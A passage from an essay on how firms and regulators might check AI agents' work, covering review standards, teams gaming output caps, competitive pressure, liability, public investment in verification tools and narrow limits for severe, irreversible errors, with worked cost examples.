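Holding agents to a stricter standard than employees can favour people who make more mistakes. At the company that doubled its pull requests, reviewers were already approving about half of all changes without comment before the increase. If a firm requires half an hour of review for an agent's letter but sends out an employee's letter unread, it may be protecting the worse writer. A fair comparison would weigh the cost of the agent's work, after whatever checks the firm can afford, against the cost of the employee's work now.

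There are still reasons to check an agent more closely at first. Forty clerks who sometimes misread a rule will do so in different ways, and a colleague may notice, but an agent can repeat the same misreading in every case until somebody stops it. Naito adds that in high-loss work, fewer errors per task are not reassuring if volume grows faster than the error rate falls. However, a firm can measure both shared errors and volume. If random audits show that the agent's mistakes, including the rare expensive ones, cause smaller total losses than the clerks' did, there is little reason left to hold the agent to a stricter standard.

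### Getting round the cap

People adapt to any limit they can see. After the European Patent Office introduced higher fees for extra claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept their patents just as broad. At offices that charge for claims but effectively not for length, applications have been getting longer for two decades. A firm that allows each engineer three agent-written changes a day should expect nine fixes to arrive in three large bundles, which are harder to review than nine separate fixes. A team could also label risky work as low-risk, or pass off an agent's work as its own.

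A cap on hours deals with bundling, because a larger change uses up more of the allowance. It doesn't stop reviewers from skimming, so the firm still has to plant errors and see how many they catch. To discourage teams from understating risk, it could send a few randomly chosen low-risk outputs to full review, and move a whole category to a higher tier if too many turn out to be dangerous. Naito concedes that submitters will eventually get around every countable measure, especially with AI to rewrite their documents. The problem is smaller inside a firm, because managers can talk to the people involved and change the rule the next week. A public limit is harder to adjust. In 2007 the US patent office capped the number of claims an applicant could make as of right, and it withdrew the rule two years later after a court challenge.

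### Rivals who don't wait

A firm that slows down may lose business to one that doesn't. The pressure is greatest among AI developers. StanislavKrym quotes Amodei as saying that leading American companies are in most cases no more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

For most firms that only use agents, being first is worth less. A rival that produces twice as much code gains little if the extra code never becomes finished software, and Chen and Stratton found that at most half of the growth in pull requests turned into finished software. Where skipping verification to move faster does win customers, a firm can't fix the problem alone, and the remedy is a rule that also binds its rivals.

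OpenAI has proposed a similar requirement for developers. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), each laboratory would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before exceeding an agreed level of capability. The first check would assess how well people can monitor the model. OpenAI does not specify the threshold or how a laboratory would pass. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* pairs joint action by laboratories with government measures that change their incentives and make monitoring easier. Lifland doubts that rules in one country are enough, since he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China.

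A shared rule for firms that use agents looks easier, because many of them compete within one country. A national rule that a person must approve every large payment would apply to all the banks there, so none would lose customers to a less careful domestic competitor. Firms that sell software worldwide would still face rivals abroad.

### Liability, better checking or narrower limits

Liability rules let a firm choose its own safeguards, and the firm usually knows more about its work than a regulator does. One firm might hire reviewers, another might buy a better model, and a third might stop using agents for refunds. Catalini and colleagues recommend liability rules that make firms pay for rare, very large losses. Liability works best when victims know what happened, the firm can pay, and money can make up for the harm, as with a wrong charge on a business customer's account. It works less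 well when a faulty agent screens out a job applicant, because the applicant may never learn why nobody called.

Investment in verification can raise output as well as safety. Catalini and colleagues argue that governments should treat checking tools and reliable reference data as public goods. For example, a thorough set of test cases for payroll tax might cost $500,000 to write and save each of 1,000 firms $2,000. No single firm would pay for it, even though the firms would save $2 million in total.

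Such spending would help most where programs can check the work, since computing power can grow as fast as the agents' output. Naito's result about hiring is much less discouraging there, because it assumes that review capacity grows linearly. Where only experienced people can judge the work, extra money may mostly raise their wages for some years. In Pinter's model, firms' own spending on checks helps most reliably when all of them pay for it by buying slightly less AI.

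Pinter's example with two industries is also a reason to avoid a uniform limit. A small charge on AI capacity in one industry made people better off, but a similar charge in the other made them worse off. Because the example uses chosen numbers, it doesn't show which real industries would fall into each group. It shows that a government would need to know how a limit in one industry affects prices and agents' behaviour in others.

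The remaining option is to limit agents only where errors are severe and hard to undo. Suppose a task is worth V when done right, the agent gets it wrong with probability p, and an error costs society D. If nobody has time to check, leaving the task undone is better when

p × D > (1 − p) × V

With V at 100 and an error rate of 5%, D has to exceed 1,900, as in the incentive example. The threshold rises to 9,900 at an error rate of 1% and 99,900 at 0.1%. As agents improve, fewer kinds of work need a limit, unless the firm also gives them access to systems where they can do more damage.

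A narrow limit also makes better use of reviewers. The damage prevented per hour of checking is the error rate times the share of errors reviewers catch times the damage per error, divided by the hours a check takes. If 5% of changes are faulty and reviewers catch 90% of the faults, a two-hour check of a refund change that could cost $10,000 prevents an average of $225 of damage per hour. A half-hour check of a receipt change that could cost $200 prevents $18 per hour. A firm that reviews everything in order of arrival gives both the same priority.

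Regulators would also find a narrow limit easier to enforce. An inspector can test whether an agent can delete a customer database without a second person's approval. It is much harder to establish whether a firm really has 30 hours of careful attention available each day, or whether its reviewers spend that time skimming.

All this depends on knowing in advance where severe errors will occur. A firm can test whether it can predict this by taking the tasks behind its serious incidents from the past few years and having people who don't know the outcomes sort them into risk tiers. If nearly all the incidents came from tasks rated high-risk, the firm can limit those tasks and check only a sample of the rest. If half came from tasks rated low-risk, limiting only the high-risk tasks would miss too many severe errors, and the firm would have better reason to cap all its agents' work until it understood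 why.
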